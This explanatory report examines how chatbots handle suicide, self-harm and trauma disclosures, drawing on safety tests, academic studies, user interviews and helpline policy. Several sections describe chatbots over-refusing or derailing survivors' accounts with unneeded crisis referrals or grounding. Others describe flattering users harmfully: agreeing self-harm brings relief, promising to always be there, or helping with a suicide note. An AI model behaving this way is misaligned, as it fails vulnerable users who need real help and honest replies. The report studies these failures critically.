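Rules abroad address related problems but not crisis response itself. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social circumstances in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not to show a helpline. Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, which leaves out some private one-to-one chatbots. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. In Australia, industry codes that took effect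 in March 2026 require companion chatbots to check users' ages and keep sexual content and material about suicide and self-harm away from children.

An Australian chatbot could comply by refusing to discuss self-harm with a child who is already harming herself. The California law partly avoids this because it requires a referral as well as limits on content.

### How often companies' own tests find failures

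OpenAI mostly reports improvements instead of failure rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the replies that fell short of the company's aims by 65% to 80%. It doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many such replies remain. A related blog post reports that in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% before the update.

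In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means that the rate rose by half, the earlier version responded safely at most two-thirds of the time, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. Both rates could be much lower. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases in which the danger became clear only gradually. Failures matter most in such cases, but the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

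Anthropic publishes absolute rates, which show the same weakness in long conversations. When Fable 5.1 received a single risky message about suicide or self-harm, without a system prompt, it gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the time (±14 points). Part of the drop occurs because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. If each of 20 replies independently had a 99.3% chance of being acceptable, about 87% of conversations would pass. The rest could come from the model losing track of the danger, or from the stricter standard, since in the longer tests Anthropic also checks, for example, whether the model asks useful questions.

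With Claude.ai's system prompt, the 60% rose to 94% (±7). Three other recent models rose similarly, from 58–69% without the prompt to 90–100% with it. A page of ordinary text evidently makes a large difference. A company that builds a companion or a tenancy assistant on the same model doesn't get this benefit unless it writes similar instructions itself.

The 2026 scores are lower than the 86% Anthropic reported in December 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 without a system prompt, but Anthropic revises its tests, so the drop may reflect harder tests rather than worse models. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported that the new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It had largely fixed this by changing the system prompt.

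The earlier report also includes a test of whether a model can recover from a bad start. Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had sometimes responded poorly to people in distress, and had newer models continue them from the middle. This is difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The conversations came from users who had pressed a feedback button, so they aren't a typical sample.

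Staff who read Fable 5.1's test conversations found some improvements that pass rates would not show. The model more often asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and it didn't promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services. But it sometimes agreed that self-harm brings relief, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help and made their earlier bad experiences with crisis services sound slightly worse. Anthropic changed the Claude.ai prompt to discourage the model from agreeing that self-harm brings relief, which partly worked. Reinforcing fears about seeking help poses a problem for a trauma-informed standard, under which a chatbot should believe people about their bad experiences with crisis services.

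### Independent tests

Outside testers have generally found that chatbots respond better to explicit statements about suicide than to less obvious signs of trouble. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as teenagers might use them. The chatbots had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and maintained this response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

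The most detailed of these tests is the assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in the weeks before the launch and ran the same messages again afterwards. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health messages called for a crisis resource. Fewer replies named a hotline after the launch than before.

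| Topic of the message | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 messages | 33% | 23% |

The fall for suicide and self-harm is the most worrying, because a hotline may not be the best referral for other topics. The share of replies that offered any resource, such as a doctor, barely changed, from 77% to 74%, and the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The reviewers also judged much of the advice clinically sound. A quarter of the messages still got no hotline, professional or medical service, while ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 messages about ADHD that did not need one. Common Sense Media worries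 that teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals will stop reading them.

The loss of questions may matter more than the loss of hotline referrals. Before the launch, almost every reply to a message that called for a crisis resource contained a question, often about immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. When one tester wrote that a friend had harmed herself, said goodbye and stopped answering, ChatGPT did not ask where the friend was. That question would have been about present safety, whereas trauma-informed practice discourages needless questions about the past. Research has found little sign that asking about suicide does harm, so dropping such questions removes something useful for no obvious benefit.

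ChatGPT kept showing its usual requests for feedback during the tests. In a conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, it asked the tester to choose between two versions of its reply. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an app store rating.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teenage settings may not have caused these differences. Common Sense Media did not measure how well its raters agreed, and all its accounts were in the San Francisco area.

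Its test of parental alerts needs even more caution. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and posed as a teenager in crisis on each one for a few minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long. Others had, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many.

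Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced an alert, so Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. A simpler explanation is that the system misses nearly everything, and its few alerts tend to come from the accounts with the most messages. Those accounts sent 792 messages that called for a crisis resource and produced four alerts, or about one per 200 messages, though OpenAI may also limit repeat alerts, in which case the rate means less. Under any of these explanations, a parent shouldn't take the lack of an alert as evidence that a child is safe. The two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after it came within an hour.

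Some specialised products respond much faster. Common Sense Media reports that, in its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But specialised apps can also be unsafe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) examined more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and rated one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk.

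### Why most alarms are false

A company could miss fewer people by making its detector more sensitive, but most users are not in danger, so even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the rest (its specificity). These two accuracy figures are invented.

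| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

The detector flags 11,335 people, about 12% of whom are at risk. If a higher threshold cut sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 99.9%, nearly half of the flags would be correct, but the detector would miss 600 people at risk instead of 150.

The Australian Psychological Society reports that OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) put weekly users at over 900 million in February 2026, which would mean about 1.35 million people if the rate had stayed the same. The estimate is based on what people write, so it misses people in danger who never mention it and includes some who would not have acted.

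With a billion weekly users, the hypothetical detector would produce more than 11 million flags a week. OpenAI would need roughly 9,400 full-time reviewers to spend two minutes on each. A small team can see only a tiny fraction of these conversations, so the company must either set a much higher threshold for human review or have software discard most of the flags first. Either way, it would miss some people whom a reviewer would have recognised as being in danger.

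How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Showing a helpline to 9,985 people who don't need it briefly irritates each of them. An unnecessary message to a parent can harm a teenager much more, particularly if the parent is violent. In eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise the alarm when there is no danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. That argument is much stronger for showing a helpline than for messaging a parent. Different steps should therefore have different thresholds, as in Trusted Contact, where a person must approve each notification.

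### Does showing a helpline help?

All these tests check whether the chatbot offered help, but not whether anyone took it. The best evidence on whether people take it comes from a trial that predates today's chatbots, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform for Increasing the Use of Crisis Services* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019). The participants used Koko, a mental health app that Morris had co-founded. A classifier picked out people whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app offered them crisis services. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use these services. The most common reasons for not using them included just wanting to chat and having thoughts that were too intense.

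The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that asked what was keeping them from using crisis services and responded to the reason they gave. Several hours later, these users reported 23% more use of crisis services than those who had not received it. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and people who had ignored the advice may have been less willing to reply. The trial did not measure whether people were safer afterwards.

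Still, this is one of the few crisis responses that researchers have tested in a randomised trial, and it would suit a chatbot well. It takes a minute, treats reluctance as reasonable and leaves the decision to the user. On its help page, Anthropic similarly answers common doubts about helplines, such as whether they cost money and whether they make a difference, but users have to find the page first. A chatbot could ask users about their doubts directly, as long as it answered truthfully. If someone is afraid that a call will bring the police to their door, the truthful answer may be that it could in some circumstances, which won't always persuade them to ring.

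The exchange is worthwhile only if helplines help. Anthropic's page states that studies "consistently show" that crisis counselling reduces distress, which is a fair description of what happens during a call. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) found that 1,085 suicidal callers in the United States were less suicidal at the end of the call than at the beginning. Among the 380 reached again in the following weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to call when they feel worst, so many would probably have felt somewhat better later anyway.

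*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and found that high-quality evidence was lacking. Researchers can't ethically stop a random half of suicidal people from calling a helpline, but they can vary how calls are handled. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) studied 17 American crisis centres that introduced a training course for counsellors in random order. Observers who listened in on calls judged that callers were less depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal by the end if their counsellor had been trained. The quality of the conversation therefore seems to matter, although the observers could only judge how callers sounded by the end of the call.

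## What happens when safety behaviour meets a person describing past trauma?

Someone describing an old assault uses many of the same words as someone in danger now. A chatbot that reacts mainly to those words may offer a breathing exercise or a helpline to a person who only wanted to tell someone what happened. The problem is especially clear in prolonged exposure therapy, where patients recount the memory in the present tense and need to stay with their distress for the treatment to work.

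### Four models in the therapist's place

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from Thousand Voices of Trauma, the collection of artificial exposure sessions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B supplied the therapist's next reply. The last two are small and cheap to run, and developers have since released much stronger models than any of the four.

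Three other models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) judged the replies, comparing each one with a reference reply from a system trained on the therapy protocol. Among other things, they rated whether the reply acknowledged the patient's distress and whether it was therapeutically appropriate, meaning close to what a therapist following the protocol would do. A score of 1.00 means every judge approved every reply.

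Nearly all the replies acknowledged the distress. Three models averaged at least 0.997 on this measure, and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.91. Appropriateness scores were lower and fell as the scenes became more severe.

| Model | Routine (12 scenes) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
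| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The last column has the most striking results, but it is the least reliable because six scenes and three judges give only 18 ratings per model. A score of 0.72 means 13 favourable ratings, and 0.22 means four. A later comparison in the same paper gives Sonnet 0.33 at this level instead of 0.72. The column for 175 scenes is much more reliable and shows a moderate drop for three models and almost none for Sonnet.

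The meaning of "imminent risk" is also unclear. The label was meant to cover acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and GPT-5.4 was used to assign it. But the only such scene printed in the paper is a patient remembering a hostage situation. GPT-5.4 seems to have labelled a memory as a present danger, which is one of the errors the researchers criticise in the models they tested. So the low scores may reflect replies to memories that read like emergencies rather than to suicidal patients. If any of the six patients were suicidal, a human therapist might also have stopped the exposure.

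### Grounding, false emergencies and crisis lines

Suhas and colleagues found three main patterns among the replies that judges had called inappropriate.

The most common problem was grounding the patient too early, with 173 cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 162 for Qwen and 139 for Gemini. In one scene, a patient is reliving a car crash. The car has stopped facing the traffic, and the patient can't move. The reference reply only asks how strong the distress is now, which lets the patient continue the account. Qwen tells the patient that they are safe in the room and asks them to breathe in slowly through the nose. Gemini directs the patient's attention to their feet on the floor, and suggests a crisis line or the emergency services if the feelings become unmanageable. Both replies are kind, but they help the patient escape from the memory, and exposure therapy is meant to reduce such avoidance.

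In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency. It told the patient who was recalling the hostage situation to obey the authorities at the scene and find somewhere secure. The researchers report this pattern only for Gemini, but their examples suggest other models did it too. When a patient recounted a past sexual assault, Qwen described it as active harm and urged the patient to contact emergency services.

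In the third pattern, models added crisis resources to an ordinary therapy exercise. Of the 274 cases, 139 came from Gemini, 83 from Qwen, 50 from GPT-OSS-20B and two from Sonnet.

These figures appear to count judges' ratings, not replies. Three judges rated each reply, so the 49 emergencies could come from as few as 17 replies. The differences between models are still large, particularly for crisis resources.

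The researchers also object to the phrase "you are safe", because patients in exposure therapy are supposed to learn that they can bear distress without being soothed. Sonnet used it in 34.4% of its replies and still scored well, so the judges can't have penalised it consistently. Outside therapy, the phrase is a problem because a chatbot can't know whether it is true. It would be false for someone whose abusive former partner is outside the building.

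### A second test, with mentions of self-harm

Suhas and colleagues then tested the four models on cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy in which the therapist helps a client to question an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. All four did well on 146 exercises selected by therapists, with overall scores between 0.93 and 0.96.

The researchers next added a sentence of distress, for example about thoughts of self-harm, to 29 exercises on everyday subjects such as housework and sleep. Qwen and Gemini were almost unaffected and scored 0.95. Sonnet fell to 0.84, mainly because it often completed the exercise and then added a check on the client's safety. GPT-OSS-20B fell to 0.74. It left out parts of the exercise or stopped mid-sentence, and twice returned nothing.

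Sonnet's lower score is debatable, because a question about safety is hardly an interruption when a client has mentioned thoughts of self-harm. Chatbots lose marks on VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test described earlier, if they don't ask about safety. By that standard, Sonnet's replies may have been better than a well-constructed exercise about housework that did not address the client's first sentence.

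The paper states that the models ranked in the same order in both therapies, but its figures don't support this. Sonnet came first in exposure and third in the harder restructuring exercises. Qwen and Gemini, which accounted for 222 of the 274 cases of misplaced crisis resources in the exposure test, had none in these exercises. One possible reason is that the models in the restructuring test had instructions not to mention crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. The paper doesn't give the instructions for the exposure test. If those instructions had no such rule, adding a sentence or two might have prevented many of the failures.

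### Did safety training cause the failures?

The paper's title blames safety training, but the experiment can't show this because the researchers tested only finished models. They would have needed to compare versions of the same model with and without that training. Their explanation is plausible, since developers reward models for reassuring people and directing them to help. But advice to breathe slowly and look around the room is also common in ordinary writing about panic, so a model could learn it before safety training begins.

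Other results fit the explanation poorly. Anthropic trains Sonnet extensively for safety, yet Sonnet did best in the exposure test. Suhas and colleagues themselves conclude that the interference depends on how a model was trained and isn't inevitable. They interpret GPT-OSS-20B's unfinished replies as avoidance of distressing material, but a small model can also stop early because it reaches a limit on output length.

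The judges are another weakness, because they agreed poorly on therapeutic appropriateness (a kappa of 0.27). Opus approved 52% of replies and GPT-5.4 approved 90%. When the researchers read the replies the judges disagreed on, they found that Opus usually recognised an exposure session, while GPT-5.4 judged the replies as if they came from an ordinary supportive conversation. No clinicians rated the replies, so nobody knows which judge was closer to an expert's view. The researchers suggest that even two therapists scoring 50 replies would help.

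A general-purpose chatbot also should not conduct exposure therapy. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), most guidance on AI and mental health recommends that AI assist practitioners rather than deliver treatment by itself. ChatGPT's inability to run an exposure session is therefore not a defect. The results matter more to companies that sell therapy products. They also matter to patients already in exposure therapy who turn to a chatbot while doing their exercises between sessions, since a soothing reply could undo some of their progress.

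### When grounding may be the right reply

Grounding is wrong in the middle of an exposure session partly because a therapist is there to help the patient through it. Someone alone at two in the morning who suddenly has a flashback has no therapist and never agreed to relive anything, so drawing their attention to the room may be what they need.

Keeping a lone user focused on a traumatic memory also carries a risk. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, cites research showing that rumination intensifies distress. A chatbot that followed the exposure protocol every night, with no plan and no endpoint, might encourage rumination instead of recovery. The experiment by Suhas and colleagues had no real users, so it can't show whether grounding or continued talk would leave such a person better off.

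Grounding is still a poor automatic response to any mention of trauma. A woman who calmly explains that she wants a female doctor because of an old assault doesn't need a prompt to notice her feet on the floor. If a user seems overwhelmed, the chatbot could offer a pause and let them decide whether to take it. If it can't tell whether something is happening now, it can ask. Testers could send a message that places an event in the past, then describe the event in the present tense, and count how often the chatbot responds with emergency instructions.

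### Users who met scripted replies

Between January and March 2024, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60 in eight countries who had used chatbots for emotional support (*It happened to be the perfect thing*, 2024). Most had used a chatbot called Pi, and most said that chatbots had improved their lives, in some cases by helping them heal from trauma. But safety measures, such as a scripted warning or a sudden referral to a professional, had disrupted conversations for a majority of them.

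Siddals and colleagues report that their participants came closest to describing harm when they talked about being rejected by a chatbot. Li, aged 18, felt rejected after showing strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." A.D., 25, began to avoid subjects that had caused the system to flag his messages. Anna, 24, told a chatbot that her local crisis line hadn't helped, but it kept directing her to a professional and repeating that it was only an AI.

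The participants had volunteered, were mostly comfortable with technology and tended to have milder problems, so the sample may be missing people whom chatbots had seriously harmed. The interviews also can't show how common such rejections are. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of students and members of the public, found that negative experiences were uncommon, though it warns that feeling helped doesn't prove that a chatbot improves mental health.

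In more recent research on refusals, *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the users had encountered refusals while seeking support. The researchers counted as a refusal any reply that did not engage with the request as the user expected, including a gentle change of subject. Some of the partial answers that companies now prefer to outright refusal would therefore still count as refusals.

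One woman felt shame when a chatbot told her she had raised something inappropriate. She still preferred an obvious refusal to a soft one, because stock phrases hidden in a friendly paragraph made it hard to tell what was going on. She has a disability and objected to suggestions that she take a walk outside. She avoided the American crisis line because she feared losing her privacy or having the police come to her door. A chatbot told one man to see a doctor after he mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older. He found this "infantilizing" because he already knew he could see one.

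Another man had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later decided the advice was right and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Anna had already tried her crisis line, so the same advice gave her nothing new. Before recommending anything, a chatbot could ask what the person has already tried.

On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals rated examples of refusals at 4.07 on average and users rated them at 3.64. Both averages are close to the midpoint, and the difference is small for a sample of 53. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so people may rate typical refusals higher.

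### From too many referrals to too few

Anna's experience might be different today, depending on which chatbot she used. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five comparisons of two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

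Neither extreme is clearly better. A chatbot that gives the same referral ten times disregards what the user has said, and one that drops the subject may never find out why they refused. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help included a question about what was getting in the way, although in the Koko trial, addressing people's reasons increased their use of crisis services. Chatbots that stopped recommending help early also tended to present themselves as the user's support. Claude Opus 5 told one user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," a promise software can't keep, though it also asked about the user's safety in the same reply.

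Real apps may behave differently because these tests used the models without an operator's instructions, and the simulated user always refused in the same words. The disclosures were also about suicide, not past trauma, so the results are weak evidence of how often a survivor who isn't suicidal would be referred elsewhere.

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress caused when a safety measure suddenly ends an emotional conversation. Their evidence is mainly one user's post on a Chinese social network and theories about attachment and therapy, so the harm is still a hypothesis. To improve refusals, they propose that the chatbot explain its limits in advance, acknowledge the user's feelings, say which rule applies and offer several safe options.

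Some of this is easy to adopt. In one sample line, the chatbot says that the limits come from its design and are not the user's fault, which is accurate and blames nobody. In another, it refers to what is "safe for both of us", as if the program were also at risk. The full procedure has around ten stages, and many users would probably recognise it as a script.

The wording of refusals has already changed considerably. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of how language models refuse, suggests that GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and offered an alternative in 4%, while GPT-5.3 apologised in 4% and offered an alternative in 85%. These figures don't show whether users feel less rejected by an alternative than by an apology, and a referral to a doctor could count as an alternative too.

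### How filters treat accounts of abuse

A survivor can't easily describe a sexual assault without using words that filters screen for. Researchers could measure the problem by giving current chatbots a large set of survivors' accounts, with permission, and counting the refusals. No one seems to have done this with accounts of sexual violence, so the evidence comes from related material.

The closest evidence comes from interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violent injuries. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small Llama models identified themes in those interviews. It reports that the models' safety limits led to "substantial narrative erasure", meaning that parts of the men's stories were lost from the analysis. But both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's assistants, and they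 were analysing interviews for researchers rather than talking with the men.

Separate filters can also react to words without regard to context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three such filters on sentences from the web. Their decisions overlapped noticeably with those of a simple list of sexual terms, especially for two of the three. They also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people (38.1% against 21.5% for Meta's Llama Guard). Two students who read a sample would have kept 91.3% of the flagged content. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Few if any of the sentences were from survivors talking about themselves.

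*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers can use to screen text, flagged historical and educational text that merely mentioned violence, including Wikipedia content about allegations of sexual misconduct. The developer decides what happens after a flag, so a flag doesn't always lead to a refusal.

Part of the problem may be that safety categories weren't designed for disclosures. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 17 sets of these categories and found no category for a user who reveals that someone else is hurting them. The sets treat child abuse as content that a model must not produce or a user must not request. A filter built on them can block a child's message about abuse, but has no label that would lead to a better reply.

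Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and do too little. Egal and Taskin sent six chatbots five invented messages written as if from children, and none of the 30 replies asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. When a child asking for homework help mentioned in passing that an adult had hurt her, the chatbots mostly carried on with the homework. Such a child may still be in danger, which is a reason to make an exception to the rule against asking for details uninvited. The study is small, and Egal and Taskin scored the replies themselves.

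*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a review of 40 papers, reports that general-purpose chatbots appeared to answer questions about partner and sexual violence accurately and consistently. However, factual questions are easier to handle than personal accounts, and Tabassum and colleagues found damaging guidance in some replies to victims' own questions.

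### The case for caution

Developers have good reason not to accept every account of abuse at face value. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* reports that some users try to make its models produce sexual content about children, including content meant to satisfy fantasies. Such a user could present the request as a memory. A filter that let every survivor write freely would also let some of these requests through, causing serious harm.

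Abusers can use chatbots too. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers sent six models 1,600 prompts designed to draw out the excuses violent partners make. Four models refused fewer than 1% of them, and their replies often played down the violence or shifted the blame. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. The study didn't test whether those two also refused survivors more often. A developer needs to know how often a model refuses each group, and could measure this with pairs of messages that use the same vocabulary, one from a survivor and one from an abuser.

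The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed argued more broadly for referring people elsewhere because they thought a model's replies in a crisis were too unpredictable to trust. One of them acknowledged, though, that giving someone only a crisis number can feel like hanging up on them. Some simulations support their concern. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. When the teenager pushed back, failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in most of the chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that some harmful replies were warm in tone, so a friendlier refusal policy wouldn't necessarily be safer.

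These arguments justify caution about what a chatbot writes more than about what a survivor is allowed to tell it. A chatbot can take someone's account seriously, help them find a lawyer or draft a message to a relative without writing any sexual detail. It usually doesn't need to decide whether the account is true, because the help would be harmless even if it were false.

The hardest requests to handle are those that need a detailed account of the trauma. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that a change to Gemini had disrupted an app that turns rape survivors' accounts into structured reports for the police, lawyers or therapists. Such a report has to state exactly what happened. This is one developer's account, but it describes a legitimate use that a cautious filter would probably block.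 A model provider could relax its filters for organisations whose identity and safeguards it had checked, and keep them stricter for anonymous users. Survivors who wanted to write a statement without going through an organisation would still face the stricter filters.

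## When should a chatbot override a user's choice?

A trauma-informed service is meant to be open with people and to leave decisions to them. Both commitments are hardest to keep when someone intends to die and refuses every offer of help. The service can accept the refusal or resort to involuntary intervention, which means acting to protect the person without their consent, for example by alerting a relative or sending emergency services.

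### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst in Washington, died by suicide in February 2025. About six months later, her best friend found her ChatGPT log. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn interviewed Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, about its contents. Rottenberg had used a prompt she found on Reddit to turn ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry. She told it that she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving. ChatGPT replied with sympathy and called her brave for telling it. She was also seeing a human therapist but did not confide in them.

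Reiley argues that a therapist who hears a specific plan has an ethical and often legal duty to act, for instance by discussing hospital admission or alerting the authorities. ChatGPT had no such duty and no way to carry it out. In an essay quoted by Futurism, she wrote that ChatGPT had helped her daughter "build a black box" that hid the severity of her distress.

The dates lend this some support. Rottenberg's parents first learned that she had considered suicide on December 14, 2024, when she called them and described it as a passing thought. If she announced her plan before Thanksgiving, an alert could have informed them of the plan at least two weeks earlier. But the alert might not have saved her. Once her parents knew, they drove to fetch her, but she convinced them that she was better, and she died about seven weeks later.

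Reiley's daughter might also have written nothing if she had known that ChatGPT could alert someone. According to RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, the Reddit prompt instructed Harry above all not to betray her confidence. Reiley believes her daughter used ChatGPT to keep her secret. She thinks many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot can't report them, and she told Hepburn she doesn't know how to resolve this.

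Much of what Reiley wants wouldn't require an alert. ChatGPT helped her daughter, Rottenberg, with a suicide note. Reiley thinks it should have declined, questioned Rottenberg's belief that she had disappointed everyone, and switched to a different mode once the plan was explicit. Declining to work on the note would also have overridden Rottenberg's choice, but without reducing her privacy or sending anyone to her door. A company can make that change without knowing who the user is. If a company does send alerts, its chatbot shouldn't agree to a prompt that demands secrecy, and should tell the user what the company might do.

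### The lawsuits

Courts may settle part of the question. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

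These are still allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (December 1, 2026) describes families who don't yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. If courts make companies pay for deaths but not for needless alerts, companies will have a reason to alert too often.

### What helplines do without consent

Helplines have faced this problem for decades. The main American one, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, is a network of more than 200 local centres that people can call, text or message online. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor first tries to involve them in keeping themselves safe, then looks for the least invasive step that would work. As a last resort, the counsellor must send emergency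 services without consent if the person remains unwilling or unable to act, or if an attempt is already in progress.

The 988 Lifeline's guide to its policy, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines "imminent risk" fairly strictly, as a belief that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future if nobody acts. A counsellor may conclude this when someone expresses both a desire and an intent to die and is able to carry it out. Someone who wishes they were dead but has no intention of acting would not normally qualify.

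Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, counted how often centres sent help. The main group of reporting centres answered 1,968,317 calls over four financial years, from 2020 to 2023, and sent emergency services on 2.0% of them. Counsellors judged 66,209 callers to be at imminent risk, with these results:

| Outcome of imminent-risk calls | Share |
|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 25.3% |
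| Emergency services sent without agreement | 24.8% |
| Emergency services sent, but could not find the person | 8.4% |
| No emergency services sent | 41.5% |

So centres sent help without the caller's agreement on about 0.8% of all calls, but on a quarter of the most serious ones. These figures are rough because the number of centres in this group that reported data fell from 92 to 20 over the period, and centres recorded their calls differently. Practice may also vary a lot. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%, although the second may have had more callers in danger.

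The current rules came partly from a finding that helplines did too little. Drapeau describes a study by Mishara and colleagues, who listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004 and found that emergency services went out in only six of 33 suicide attempts in progress. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellors did not try to start a rescue.

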